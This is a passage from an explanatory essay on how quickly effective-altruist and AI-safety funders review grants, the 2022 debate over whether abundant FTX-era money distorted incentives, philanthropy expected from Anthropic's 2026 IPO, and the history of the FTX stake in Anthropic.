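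At the Long-Term Future Fund, too, the average wait was much longer than the typical one, with a mean response time of 54 days since the fund began. A few very late answers can produce such a gap. If nine applicants wait 29 days and a tenth waits 279, the median is 29 and the mean is 54. For someone who has to answer a job offer, an unpredictable reply can be worse than a slow one with a firm date. Bergal apologised for setting false expectations about speed and reliability, and changed the application form to tell people with urgent deadlines to apply elsewhere too.

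The Future Fund's collapse made this worse. More people applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, each decision mattered more because there was less money in the field, and at least one manager was too busy with the aftermath of FTX to do much else.

A funder's speed depends on how many people must agree to a grant, as well as how many hours they work. According to IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH*, the National Science Foundation moved faster than the NIH during the pandemic partly because its own staff could decide on grants, while Congress requires the NIH to seek outside peer review for most of its grants. A Future Fund regrant likewise needed only the regrantor and a few staff to agree.

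The fast funders did little to check on projects after funding them. Fast Grants asked for open-access papers and a one-paragraph update each month. The Future Fund closed before publishing its planned review of the regrants. Open Philanthropy's program officers had an advantage because they stayed in one field for years and could see what a group had done before renewing its grant.

In 2022, none of these funders publicly explained most of its decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund had done so until the previous year. In EA Funds' *December 2021* report, for example, it justified a $60,000 grant to Peter Hartree for independent study by citing his earlier work, very strong references and history of independent projects. Readers could see that the case rested on the person, and could disagree. Bergal stopped requiring such reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications, and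 she thought making more good grants was more valuable than explaining them. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the fund's money went to grants it did not list at all.

### When is a slower review worth it?

The answer depends on how much harm the review prevents and how much value good projects lose while they wait. The following numbers are purely illustrative. A funder has 100 proposals, of which 80 would each do 1 unit of good and 20 would each lose half a unit. If the funder approves everything at once, the total is

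80 − 20 × 0.5 = 70

A slow review stops half of the bad projects but costs each good project a share x of its value. The total is then

80(1 − x) − 10 × 0.5 = 75 − 80x

This is higher than 70 only if x is below 5/80, or 6.25%. For a one-year project, that means losing a little over three weeks of useful work.

If the batch also included one proposal that would do 20 units of harm, and only the slow review would stop it, the review would prevent 25 units of loss instead of 5. The limit on x would rise to 25/80, or about 31%. A single dangerous project justifies much more delay than ten mediocre ones. But dangerous projects may be rare. If only one batch in ten contained one, the review would prevent an average of 7 units of loss, and the limit would be 8.75%.

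Pandemic research loses value quickly. If it loses half its value with every six months of delay, taking two weeks instead of 48 hours would reduce its value by about 4.5%. That is just within the 6.25% limit, so it was reasonable for Fast Grants to take up to two weeks in its later rounds. Taking 200 days would lose more than half the value, which is too much even with the 20-unit disaster in the batch. That disaster would justify a review of about 100 days at most.

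A student seeking a stipend for summer research loses nothing if the answer comes in April instead of March, but may lose everything if it comes after they have had to accept another job. If one month's delay causes a tenth of the students to take other jobs, x is about 10%, which is too great a loss to justify catching a few weak proposals. A bad stipend also wastes only a few thousand dollars. Quick decisions make sense here, but so does opening applications the previous autumn, which would give the funder months to review them without anyone missing the summer. Speed matters more for opportunities nobody could have scheduled, such as the regrant that reached the law student Braden Leach while he had another offer.

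AI safety projects vary the most in how much harm they could do. Paying a researcher to read and write can do little damage. Other projects could help companies build more capable AI, give attackers a useful method, or approach politicians so badly that they stop listening to anyone on the subject. A two-month delay takes up about 6% of a three-year project's working time. If the researcher also has a one-in-ten chance of taking another job while waiting, the expected loss rises to about 15%. That is too much for an ordinary project, but acceptable if the review has a good chance of catching a dangerous one. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years will consider a lost month more serious, and will also worry more about projects that bring it closer.

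The funder can decide most proposals quickly and slow down only for those that might be dangerous. Suppose a reviewer takes a quick look and flags ten proposals, of which eight are good and one is the 20-unit disaster. Reviewing those ten slowly would be worthwhile even if the delay ruined all eight good ones, because the funder would lose 8 units and save 20. The Future Fund followed roughly this policy with its regrants. The policy fails if the first reviewer misses the dangerous project, so that reviewer needs to know the field.

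### Does fast review pick worse projects?

The founders of Fast Grants thought that more time for review would have changed few of their decisions. They listed several successes, including Yale's SalivaDirect test, which used saliva instead of a nasal swab, and support for laboratories that helped increase American monitoring of new Covid variants about sixfold. By mid-2021, about 356 papers had credited the program. The founders also said that many grants did not seem to have led to useful discoveries, which would probably be true of any funding method.

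Judging whether fast review chooses projects as well as slower review requires a comparison, not just a list of successes. Fast Grants could have given a few hundred of its applications to a second panel with several weeks to read them, then followed the projects on which the two panels disagreed. Nobody seems to have done this or published any other independent evaluation. Center for Open Science director Brian Nosek welcomed the new experiments in funding, but told Stiffman that many well-intentioned efforts to improve science had begun without good evidence of whether they worked.

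Governments have the same gap in their evidence. The Federation of American Scientists has called on Congress to request an official report on what the government's fast Covid programs achieved, including one at the NIH for developing tests.

There is better evidence that hurried reviewers favour familiar people. The founders of Fast Grants had expected to find promising scientists outside the most prestigious universities, because they assumed that scientists at those universities had plenty of money. Instead, a large share of the grants went to the top twenty institutions, even though reviewers did not formally count reputation. The founders concluded that even leading scientists were short of money. Another possible explanation is that reviewers from top universities, with a few minutes per application, trusted the names they knew.

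Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, described this problem in a comment on Bergal's post. Managers with little time relied on their personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. They also struggled to fund new organisations with large budgets or unfamiliar plans, because those took longest to assess. Her fund was slower than the Future Fund but had the same difficulty, which suggests that the time managers have to read applications matters more than how quickly they reply. If she is right, the main harm of hasty review is that it overlooks good applicants the managers don't know, and these applicants don't appear in lists of funded projects.

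Spotting harmful projects may depend more on the evaluator's experience than on the time spent, so a quick review by an expert may protect a funder better than a long one by a newcomer. Bergal found that weaker evaluators sometimes missed a consideration that made a grant look pretty bad to her. They also wanted to reject some projects she thought were really good. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, said that quite a few grants that look borderline to some people look harmful to others, especially more experienced managers.

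The Survival and Flourishing Fund has built a partial test into its own quick grants. In its speculation grants, individuals called Speculators can recommend grants between the main rounds without waiting for a committee. The next main round then evaluates what they funded, and the result changes how much they can recommend in future. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives this example:

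1. A Speculator with a budget of $200,000 recommends a $50,000 grant, which leaves $150,000.
2. In the next round, recommenders judge that the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best opportunities.
3. Jaan Tallinn, the donor, decides how much to put back into all the Speculators' budgets. If this comes to three times the total value of their grants, this Speculator gets $99,000 and now has $249,000.

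If the recommenders had valued the grant at only $5,000, the Speculator would have got $15,000 back and ended with $165,000. When a Speculator is also a recommender, the calculation leaves out their own opinion.

This gives Speculators a reason to choose carefully even when they choose quickly. But the recommenders score the grant at the next round, often before anyone can know how the project turned out, so the score mostly measures whether the recommenders, deciding more slowly as a group, agree with the Speculator. Speculators may also learn to predict the recommenders' tastes, as the Future Fund's regrantors might have done with its staff.

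### Quick money for AI safety since 2022

The Speculators' combined budget for speculation grants grew from about $4 million at the start to about $20 million by February 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A grant can come through within a week, but the fund sets no deadline for a decision, and some Speculators wait until after the main round's deadline to see who else has applied. Applicants now need a speculation grant to be sure of consideration in the main round.

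Lightspeed Grants offered $5 million in the summer of 2023, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. People could ask for $5,000 to $5 million with a form that took an hour or two. Those who chose a faster option would hear within 14 days, and everyone else within 30 to 60. One applicant who needed a quick answer got it within a week but was still waiting for the money two months later. A fast decision can help someone turn down another job, but they still need a way to cover living expenses until the grant arrives.

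Oliver Habryka, whose team ran Lightspeed, has since started Lightcone Commons, where several donors share applications and evaluators. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected donors to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round and planned another round every three months. People who applied by August 23, 2026 were due to hear by about October 23. Someone who applied a day late would wait five months, until January, to hear. Donors then have up to two months to send the money, so payment could come seven months after the application. The platform also offers immediate grants for urgent projects, and each donor decides how much further review those need.

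The Long-Term Future Fund, which had switched from three fixed rounds a year to year-round applications under Bergal, closed in 2026 after making more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Its managers wanted to spend their time on other work, and unusual grants, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, had taken a disproportionate amount of legal effort. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* also argues that the field needs more hours of evaluation less than it needs people who notice important things that others have missed. People usually learn to do this by running organisations or doing research themselves. This is a reason to prefer part-time grantmakers, even though part-time work had made the fund slow.

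EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and typically makes grants below $150,000. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that speed matters because people who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a safer job instead. The new team promised quick and reliable answers but declined to set a target in days until it could meet one. It asked people to judge it by its quarterly reports, the first of which it planned to publish by the end of 2026.

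Smaller funders have also made speed part of their appeal. Manifund emphasises moving money quickly, partly inspired by Fast Grants and the Future Fund. *Find funding fast* (2026) recommends two others for their speed: Rapid Grants from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, and AISTOF, a fund run by JueYan Zhang.

The largest sums still come more slowly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended about $34 million in its 2025 main round, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Its main rounds have usually taken two or three months from application to decision, and about five in one year. SFF explained that applicants who missed the April 22 deadline for the 2026 main round had to wait for the next one, though they could still receive a speculation grant.

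When Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, it told applicants for longtermist grants to allow up to three months. The total budget for speculation grants in early 2025 was about 2% of what Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to spend on AI safety in 2026. Quick funds can help a person or a small group get started, but an organisation that needs several million dollars a year usually has to plan around a slower funder.

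## Did abundant money distort incentives?

Abundant money probably did distort incentives, but nobody measured by how much. In the spring of 2022, effective altruists argued in public about what billions of dollars in new funding would do to their movement, and both sides relied mostly on anecdotes. The fear that too much depended on a single donor proved justified within months, but the evidence for the other fears is still thin.

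### From a basement to billions

In 2013, the Centre for Effective Altruism worked from a poorly lit basement room at an Oxford estate agent's. About a dozen people shared it, lunch was baguettes and hummus every day, and salaries started at £15,000. The centre could pay its staff only because MacAskill had lent it his life savings of £7,000. He described this on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2022 to show how much had changed. By then Bankman-Fried had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give nearly all of it away.

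Others had already started to worry. In March, Nathan Young published "I feel anxious that there is all this money around". He wrote that he had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university, and found it surreal that he could now consider applying for five times as much. In April, George Rosenfeld argued that free spending could damage the movement's image and its judgement, although he thought most of it was worthwhile. The same month, someone called CitizenTen published "The Vultures Are Circling", about people who were after easy money. In May, Ben Kuhn argued that the biggest danger was grift, by which he meant people who don't share the movement's values using it to gain money and power. "The funding conversation we left unfinished", an essay from December 2025, lists these posts and several others from the same period.

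### The cost of spending too little

MacAskill shared many of these worries, but he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. He pointed out that people criticise wasteful organisations but don't criticise anyone for failing to start an organisation. He guessed that the Future Fund might give away $300 million in 2022. A 5% return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang would be about $1.5 billion, so after grants at that rate their wealth would still grow by $1.2 billion a year while people died of malaria and existential risks went unaddressed.

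He also defended funding many projects that fail. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 and 99 of them achieve nothing. The other one reveals a way to spend $100 million that does 20% more good than the funder's next-best option. That discovery is worth $20 million, twice what all the grants cost. If this is right, a list of failed grants from 2022 would prove little by itself. Critics would have to show that the successes were too few or too small to make up for the failures.

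Another option was to invest the money and give it away later. At 7% a year, $1 million grows to $868 million in a century. Two commenters on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* disagreed about whether that would be better than giving now. One calculated that $1 million could save about 285 lives today at $3,500 each. If poor countries had become rich by 2126, saving a life there might cost $9 million, as it does in the United States now, and the $868 million would save only 96.

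The other imagined a country that would stagnate for 200 years unless someone helped. Spending $1 million now would have a 1% chance of starting growth there, and spending the larger sum in 100 years would have a 4% chance. Giving now would add an expected 1% × 200 = 2 years of prosperity, and waiting would add 4% × 100 = 4 years. So whether it is better to give now or wait depends on how long poverty would last without help, which neither of them could know.

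Saving FTX grant money would not have preserved it for charity, because the bankruptcy estate could try to recover grants, and unspent money was the easiest to recover.

### Does extravagance put people off?

Rosenfeld had begun to hear more objections to the movement's spending than to its ideas. People asked him whether flying him across the Atlantic for a conference was a good use of charitable money, or whether sending privileged students to a rented house for the weekend was really the most effective way to do good. Some of the doubters were committed members of student groups.

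If such people leave, the movement loses those who care most about waste. Others may not notice, because those who leave rarely explain why and those who stay weren't bothered by the spending. MacAskill took this seriously, and thought it was rational for outsiders to trust frugal people more, because living on rice and beans is easier for someone who is morally committed than for someone who is faking it. He called a bad reputation one of the leading threats to the movement's existence.

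But frugality puts people off too. One commenter recalled that when he first encountered effective altruism, its reluctance to spend money on retreats and salaries made him doubt that members took their own ideals seriously. Another, who had hired people, heard candidates ask why the pay was so high less often than they asked why such important work didn't pay above market rates. Frugality could also exclude people with children or without family money.

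To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to ask people who had left. Harvard's effective altruism group asked participants at a spring retreat how uncomfortable the spending had made them, but the organiser admitted that people who accept a free retreat are the wrong sample. A better test would have been to randomly assign student groups a generous or a small budget and compare who was still involved a year later.

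How extravagant something looks is also only loosely related to its cost. MacAskill knew of a conference that drew complaints because its venue looked grand, although a charitable foundation owned the building and it was one of the cheaper options.

### Belief that pays

Rosenfeld's second worry was that money could bias even honest people. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free book about effective altruism and becomes interested. If the student starts a longtermist group, organisations will pay for their time, fly them to conferences and buy whatever the group needs. No other student society offers anything like this. The student now has several reasons to find longtermism convincing, some of which have nothing to do with whether it is true.

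Financial incentives to agree are more dangerous for longtermism than for most beliefs because its mistakes take so long to discover. A charity that hands out bed nets can count malaria cases, but someone who works to prevent a catastrophe in 2070 may never learn whether the work helped. A mistaken argument can therefore survive for decades if people are paid to believe it. Rosenfeld said he had spoken to several organisers who were not convinced of longtermism but followed the money anyway. He also noted that grant recipients would find it harder to publish a critical post like his.

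The fund could have tested this by surveying open-call applicants just above and just below the cut-off, before and after the decision, but nobody seems to have tried. If confidence in longtermism had risen much more among the successful applicants, money would have been the likely reason.

MacAskill's main remedy was to have more funders with different views, which he said was a major reason for the regranting program. He also thought that money was a smaller threat to good thinking than people's deference to those they considered especially clever. The fund also paid for a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Such prizes reward people for questioning ideas, but they do less for an employee who wants to question the funder they need to renew their salary next year.

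### People who pretend

CitizenTen reported people online saying "all I had to do was pretend to care about x", and Discord groups that shared ways to get through the admission process for grants. The Atlas Fellowship was offering teenagers $50,000 with no conditions, which CitizenTen pointed out was more than most adults earn in a year. When a reader asked how common all this was, CitizenTen replied that it was not yet very common, and that the evidence was hearsay, anecdotes and conversations.

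Kuhn made the strongest theoretical case. He thought the movement could survive grifters taking half the money and making it half as effective, when the best projects are many times as good as the average. But he worried that their share would keep rising. People who want power above all have a reason to promote one another, hide bad results and push out honest colleagues, and other honest people leave because they dislike working with them. He expected that without countermeasures, the grifters' share would end up close to 100%.

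Kuhn's evidence came mainly from companies. At one, several senior people signed a memo opposing the promotion of a manager they considered disastrous. The promotion failed that time but went through in the next round. He could recall the effective altruism movement expelling only one grifter. He also knew someone whose project had a weak case by its donors' own standards, though he thought it would be very valuable if it succeeded.

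Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, expected that within five years somebody would be working full-time on how to get money or status from the movement's leaders. He compared this to a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so they offer less, owners of good cars stop selling, and mostly bad cars remain. Habryka thought it would similarly become harder, though not impossible, to trust people who joined after the money arrived.

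Several readers thought Kuhn exaggerated. They argued that a grantee would eventually have to show results to get more money, and that someone who simply wanted to cheat people could earn more elsewhere. Another reader then asked for an example of an AI safety organisation that had lost funding because of poor results. Commenters gave one public example, so the need to show results may have been a weaker safeguard than people assumed.

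MacAskill and others pointed out that the fund had rejected about 96% of open-call applications. This shows that the fund did not give money to everyone who asked, but it is little evidence of how many grantees were sincere. A high rejection rate also does not necessarily mean careful selection. A commenter on Beckstead's post noted that a Walmart in Washington had reportedly rejected 97.4% of its job applicants in 2014. The fund was also much more likely to accept applications that focused squarely on its areas of interest, so the overall rate overstates how strict it was with those applicants.

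Suppose 5% of applicants are pretending, and that tailoring their proposals makes them twice as likely as honest applicants to succeed. They will get

(2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 95) = 9.5%

of the grants, whether the fund accepts 4% of applications or 40%. A funder has to make pretending less profitable relative to honest work, and rejecting more people doesn't necessarily do that.

CitizenTen opposed stricter standards because they would make the movement as cautious as other funders, and loyalty tests because they would drive out people who disagree. A commenter on Kuhn's post preferred the example of CEEALAR, a hostel in Blackpool, England, where people live cheaply while studying or doing research. It accepts a high proportion of applicants but pays them very little, and residents would find it hard to keep pretending in front of housemates. In 2025, a commenter on *The funding conversation we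 left unfinished* suggested that applicants first do some original work on the problem they want money for.

### Cheap money and expensive time

A funder with more money than projects has less reason to compare ways to spend it. Rosenfeld pointed out that about $5,000 given to the best global health charities saves a life, and suggested choosing cheaper hotels and booking flights earlier. MacAskill added that a mediocre charity can continue as long as someone funds it, whereas an unprofitable company eventually goes bankrupt.

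The Future Fund did not calculate the value of most of its grants. Beckstead told a reader that staff made rough cost-benefit estimates when they disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area, which covered only a minority of decisions. Otherwise they relied more on how important the problem was, how concrete the plans were and how fast the budget could sensibly grow. The fund also asked the public to report bad grants, but Beckstead mainly wanted to hear about problems people could notice without "a fancy calculation". Such reports would reveal scandals, but they would miss projects that simply achieved too little for the money.

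The best reply was that members' time had become scarcer than money. One commenter thought it plainly wasteful for someone earning more than $50 an hour not to hire a cleaner, or for a student group to save money by taking a small table at a fair when a larger one would attract more people. Worrying about small savings could also distract people from much bigger decisions.

MacAskill took the reasoning further, arguing that if a retreat costs $200 per person and has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of inspiring a participant to earn and donate $100 million, the expected donations exceed the cost. He thought the true probability was far higher. But the same reasoning would justify spending $2,000 per person at 1 in 50,000 and $20,000 at 1 in 5,000, and nobody can tell these probabilities apart. MacAskill accepted that organisers should still choose a cheaper retreat if it worked as well, but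 the calculation gives them no clear spending limit.

His estimate of past returns had another weakness, which was that it relied heavily on FTX wealth. He calculated that outreach had raised more than $30 billion at a cost of about $200 million, a ratio of 150 to 1. Bankman-Fried accounted for $24 billion of this. The remaining $6 billion gives a ratio of 30 to 1, which is still excellent, but it includes Wang's shares in FTX. MacAskill had said that outreach looked very good even without FTX, and he may have been right, but the most impressive figures in favour of spending freely depended on a fortune that disappeared six months later.

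Critics would need the cost of similar events before and after 2021, and some measure of what each achieved, to confirm that spending discipline had slipped. The 2022 posts included neither. Rosenfeld suggested that university groups publish such figures.

### Recruiting recruiters

By mid-June, the fund had committed $34 million to projects it classed as effective altruism and $20 million to AI. Some critics worried more about what the money was encouraging able people to do than about waste. If organising groups becomes comfortable and prestigious, people who could have done research may recruit others instead, and their recruits may do the same.

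One commenter was sad that organising was now "a comfortable and status-y option". The previous generation had often given up income and security to do it, and the commenter trusted the typical newcomer much less. The director of the German effective altruism organisation replied that the work was still hard, paid less than he and his colleagues could earn elsewhere, and usually brought less status than research.

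A talented person who spends a year persuading one equally able person to make a career of AI safety has probably achieved more than they would have by doing research that year. The advantage disappears if the recruit would have joined anyway or becomes another organiser who recruits nobody. Following organisers and their recruits for five years would show how often each happens, but in 2022 most of them had only just started, so people could only guess.

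### One donor

Critics also worried about how much depended on the fund. One commenter on Beckstead's post argued that Fast Grants could be informal because it added only a little to the more than $40 billion a year that the National Institutes of Health provides. FTX's foundation was on its way to becoming the largest funder in effective altruism, so its habits would define how the movement made grants.

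A rejection from such a funder can do damage beyond the lost money. Another commenter said that established organisations had received nothing, or much less than they asked for, with no explanation, and that their other supporters then wanted to know what this implied about the quality of the project and its leaders.

Beckstead replied that explaining more than 1,600 rejections would take too much staff time and that a few angry applicants might publicise a badly worded answer or threaten to sue. A former employee of the recruitment company TripleByte described a quicker method, in which interviewers ticked boxes and software assembled an email from prewritten paragraphs. Giving feedback took about 30 seconds per candidate, and the lawsuits people feared did not happen. He added that rejected applicants invent their own explanations if they get none, and that the explanations he had heard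 in effective altruism were mostly very cynical.

Another reader asked whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" in the fund's name, since any scandal at the company would then hurt effective altruism. Nobody answered the question, which had a modest number of votes two months before FTX collapsed.

MacAskill mentioned that funding could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes". But he thought it was more likely to grow, and that the movement should prepare especially for growth because it could do more good with more money. Preparing for growth makes sense for plans that are easy to reverse, but it is riskier for salaries and careers, because someone who leaves a job to work on a two-year grant can't easily go back if the donor can no longer fund it.

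### What Beckstead conceded

Beckstead accepted several of the criticisms. He wrote that there were "important and reasonable concerns" about spending too quickly and without enough oversight, and that some grantees might be "spending more than is optimal", partly because of the fund. He also wrote that the fund had told people too little about its work. The team had started to treat grants for building the effective altruism community as more sensitive in response to feedback.

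Beckstead rejected the idea that the fund approved grants carelessly. Besides the checks on each grant, two people had reviewed every open-call application, and more than a dozen outside advisers regularly helped. Bankman-Fried commented that he agreed with everything Beckstead had said.

Beckstead was less convincing about community building. He said the fund had done little of it, all very recently, and was not the main funder of most of the spending people were complaining about. That may have been true of the free dinners and flights. But in the figures that Beckstead and colleagues published a few weeks later, effective altruism was the largest funding area, with much of the money going to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

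### What later evidence shows

Bankman-Fried's theft of FTX customers' money doesn't show whether abundant funding distorted incentives, because it was a crime by the donor, and the critics had worried about how recipients would behave. A donor's honesty doesn't determine whether the grants are sensible or the applicants sincere. In any survey of the movement taken after November 2022, discomfort about spending would also be hard to separate from anger about the fraud.

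The clearest damage came from dependence on one donor. One effective altruist, looking back in 2026, said that people had left jobs to start AI safety organisations because so much money was available. A few months later FTX's money was gone, more people were competing for the remaining funding, and the standard for getting a grant was much higher. The same person guessed that perhaps hundreds had made damaging career decisions they would not have made without FTX. That guess is consistent with the surge in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund after the collapse.

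Some people seem to have taken part only for the money, including at least two of the roughly 100 students on the summer course in machine learning safety. That share is far below Kuhn's 100%, although the organisers would not have noticed anyone who convincingly pretended to be interested in the subject.

The Atlas Fellowship, which had received $5 million from the fund, later shut down its program, saying that the funding situation had changed, its programs had been less effective than expected, and some staff thought they could do more good in AI safety. This suggests that one of the fund's larger grants did not succeed. Atlas also closed a disappointing project and explained why, which MacAskill had wanted the movement to celebrate. He had praised No Lean Season, a global development program that closed after a trial found a smaller effect than its founders had hoped.

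The most notorious purchase of the period was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that Effective Ventures bought in 2022 as a conference venue, with money from Open Philanthropy rather than the Future Fund. Effective Ventures put the house up for sale in 2024. Newspapers often used it as an example of extravagance, so Rosenfeld was right that a single purchase could attract headlines for years.

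Some organisations voluntarily returned their FTX money. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* cites BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk, as an example. Returning the money is mild evidence that these organisations cared about more than funding, though recipients also had legal reasons to cooperate with FTX's bankruptcy estate.

No one appears to have audited the 2022 grants for waste or misuse. The fund closed before its planned review, it never published most of its small grants, and many projects lost their funding partway through, so the small number of documented cases is weak evidence that such problems were rare. The taste for glamour also seems to have continued after the money was gone. In early 2024 the blogger Ozy complained that some effective altruists were still drawn to travel, adventure and famous people, and said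 the culture should focus on getting the most from every dollar.

### The argument returns with Anthropic's money

FTX's collapse ended the debate about abundant money before anyone worked out how it affects a community that relies on trust. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* reopened the debate because its author expected Anthropic's staff to become rich and give to effective altruist causes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* also predicts that effective altruism will have an outsized influence on where that money goes.

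Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is 700 times what the Future Fund had committed by September 2022. If the founders gave away 5% of that $112 billion each year and a tenth of each year's giving went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year from them, more than three times the Future Fund's total commitments.

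Few people are available to decide where the money should go. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If they are overloaded, they may rely on people they know, as managers at the Long-Term Future Fund did.

Many people will be giving this money, so one person's mistakes should matter less than Bankman-Fried's did. But most of their wealth is in Anthropic shares. If the share price halves, all their donations will shrink together, and charities that have hired staff in the expectation of money from several Anthropic donors may be nearly as exposed as those that relied on one donor.

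The new donors also have a conflict of interest that was less important in 2022. A successful campaign to pause AI development could reduce the value of their shares. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* feared that people would stop defending such campaigns, without being told to, because they didn't want to annoy donors. Grantmakers might also avoid recommending pause campaigns to other clients. Critics could then portray AI safety groups as lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders. Another effective altruist expects the money to go overwhelmingly to technical research, which AI companies welcome, with very little going to activism or regulation that would restrict them.

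The first commenter proposed several remedies:

- Organisations could disclose how much of their money comes from people with large financial interests in AI companies.
- They could limit that share, and those that advise on AI policy could refuse large gifts from such people altogether.
- Sensitive organisations could get longer grants, with some independent protection against a donor who declines to renew.
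- Other donors could pay for critical examination of the work that AI insiders fund.

The limits would hurt small groups with few other donors. Disclosure takes little effort and would let outsiders check whether an organisation's views follow its funding.

Another commenter thought the whole discussion was premature. The commenter argued that rich donors usually hire their own staff and choose their own charities, as Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Jaan Tallinn have done, so the money might never pass through the movement. If it did, people could adapt as it arrived. The experience of 2022 counts against waiting, because the Future Fund committed $132 million in its first four months, while people were still arguing about its effects.

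Better grantmaking rules would not address a more basic objection from outside the movement. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, considers it bad in itself that the IPO has made so many effective altruists rich.

Anthropic faces a version of CitizenTen's problem. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company worries about staff who put money before its mission, and asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question has the same weakness as a grant application, because a candidate who cares only about money can easily guess what the company wants to hear.

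Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. That leaves charities a few months to decide what they will accept, and from whom, before the largest donations become possible.

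## What happened to Bankman-Fried's stake in Anthropic?

FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.34 billion. The same shares were worth about $43.3 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day on the stock market, November 19, 2026.

The stake was an investment by Bankman-Fried's companies, not a grant from the Future Fund. At $500 million, it was about three times the total the fund had committed by September 2022. After FTX collapsed, the administrators could sell the shares Alameda had received for its investment. The grants had left them nothing to sell, so they had to ask recipients to return the money.

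### The purchase

Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in early 2021. Mutual acquaintances soon introduced him to Bankman-Fried, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026), which draws on a New York Times interview with Bankman-Fried. Anthropic's lab then had about 40 people and had not yet released its chatbot, Claude. It had raised $124 million in its first funding round, the Series A, led by Jaan Tallinn, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

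An entity linked to Alameda committed the $500 million in October 2021, and the money became about 44.5 million preferred shares in Anthropic's Series B the following year, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an automated summary of reporting by the news site Decrypt. Reports that date Bankman-Fried's investment to late 2021 are therefore consistent with Anthropic's announcement of the Series B in April 2022. He had committed the money about four months before the Future Fund opened.

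Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $580 million Series B, or about 86%. That was about 71% of the $704 million Anthropic had raised across both rounds. Anthropic named Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, who also donated to the Future Fund, among the smaller Series B investors.

Alameda paid about $11.23 a share and got roughly 13.5% of the company. That implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion for Anthropic, slightly more than the $3.4 billion given in Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024).

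Bankman-Fried's companies owned more than an eighth of Anthropic but had no formal say in how it was run, because their shares were non-voting and he was kept off the board. Amodei later told interviewers that Bankman-Fried had seemed enthusiastic about AI and concerned about its safety, but that there were enough warning signs for Anthropic to impose these limits.

Both sides have described safety as part of the reason for the deal. Grigera Naón reports that Bankman-Fried and Amodei shared concerns about the risks of powerful AI. When Anthropic announced the round, it said the money would help it build large-scale infrastructure for studying and improving the safety of AI models. But an investor who expected AI to be dangerous could also expect it to be profitable, and Bankman-Fried was making many other investments at the time. The lack of voting rights fits either motive, since an investor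 who mainly wanted a return would not need them and one who trusted Amodei to handle safety might not ask for them.

### How 13.5% became 7.84%

By early 2024, Alameda's stake in Anthropic had fallen to 7.84%, although Alameda had not sold any shares. Anthropic had issued new shares to later investors and to its staff, which diluted the stake by reducing the percentage of the company that each existing share represented. For example, an investor who owns 14 of a company's 100 shares has 14% of it. If the company then sells 70 new shares to other people, those 14 shares are only 8.2% of the total.

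Alameda's 44.5 million shares in Anthropic were 13.5% of the company's roughly 330 million shares in 2022. By 2024, Anthropic had added about 240 million shares, bringing the total to roughly 570 million and reducing Alameda's stake to 7.84%.

Dilution doesn't necessarily make an investor poorer, because the company receives money for the new shares. Anthropic's later investors paid much more per share than Alameda had, and by 2024 Alameda's smaller stake was worth more than twice what Alameda had paid.

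### The criminal trial

The stake became an issue at Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023. Amazon had just agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and the company's value was reportedly about to rise several times over. Prosecutors asked Judge Lewis Kaplan to keep the jury from hearing how much the shares had come to be worth.

The money for the shares came from FTX customers' deposits, according to Basis Desk. At the trial, an accounting professor testifying for the prosecution traced deposits through Alameda into investments, property and political donations. The defence wanted to answer that some of the investments had been good. His lawyers argued that Bankman-Fried had not meant to defraud anyone if he had honestly believed that Alameda owned enough to repay everyone.

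Kaplan excluded the evidence. Bankman-Fried was charged with obtaining and using customers' money by deceiving them, and that crime was complete when he took the money, regardless of any later gain. A share price in 2023 was also weak evidence of what he knew or intended in 2021, and jurors might have wrongly concluded that there was no crime if the customers could be repaid. At the sentencing, Kaplan compared him to a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a shorter sentence because he can repay his victims from the winnings. The appeals court later accepted the same reasoning.

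The stake would not have allowed FTX to repay its customers when they wanted their money in November 2022. The gap in their accounts was about $8 billion. Nobody could have sold half a billion dollars of shares in a private company within a few days, and even the price the administrators got in 2024 would have covered only about a sixth of the gap.

### The bankruptcy sale

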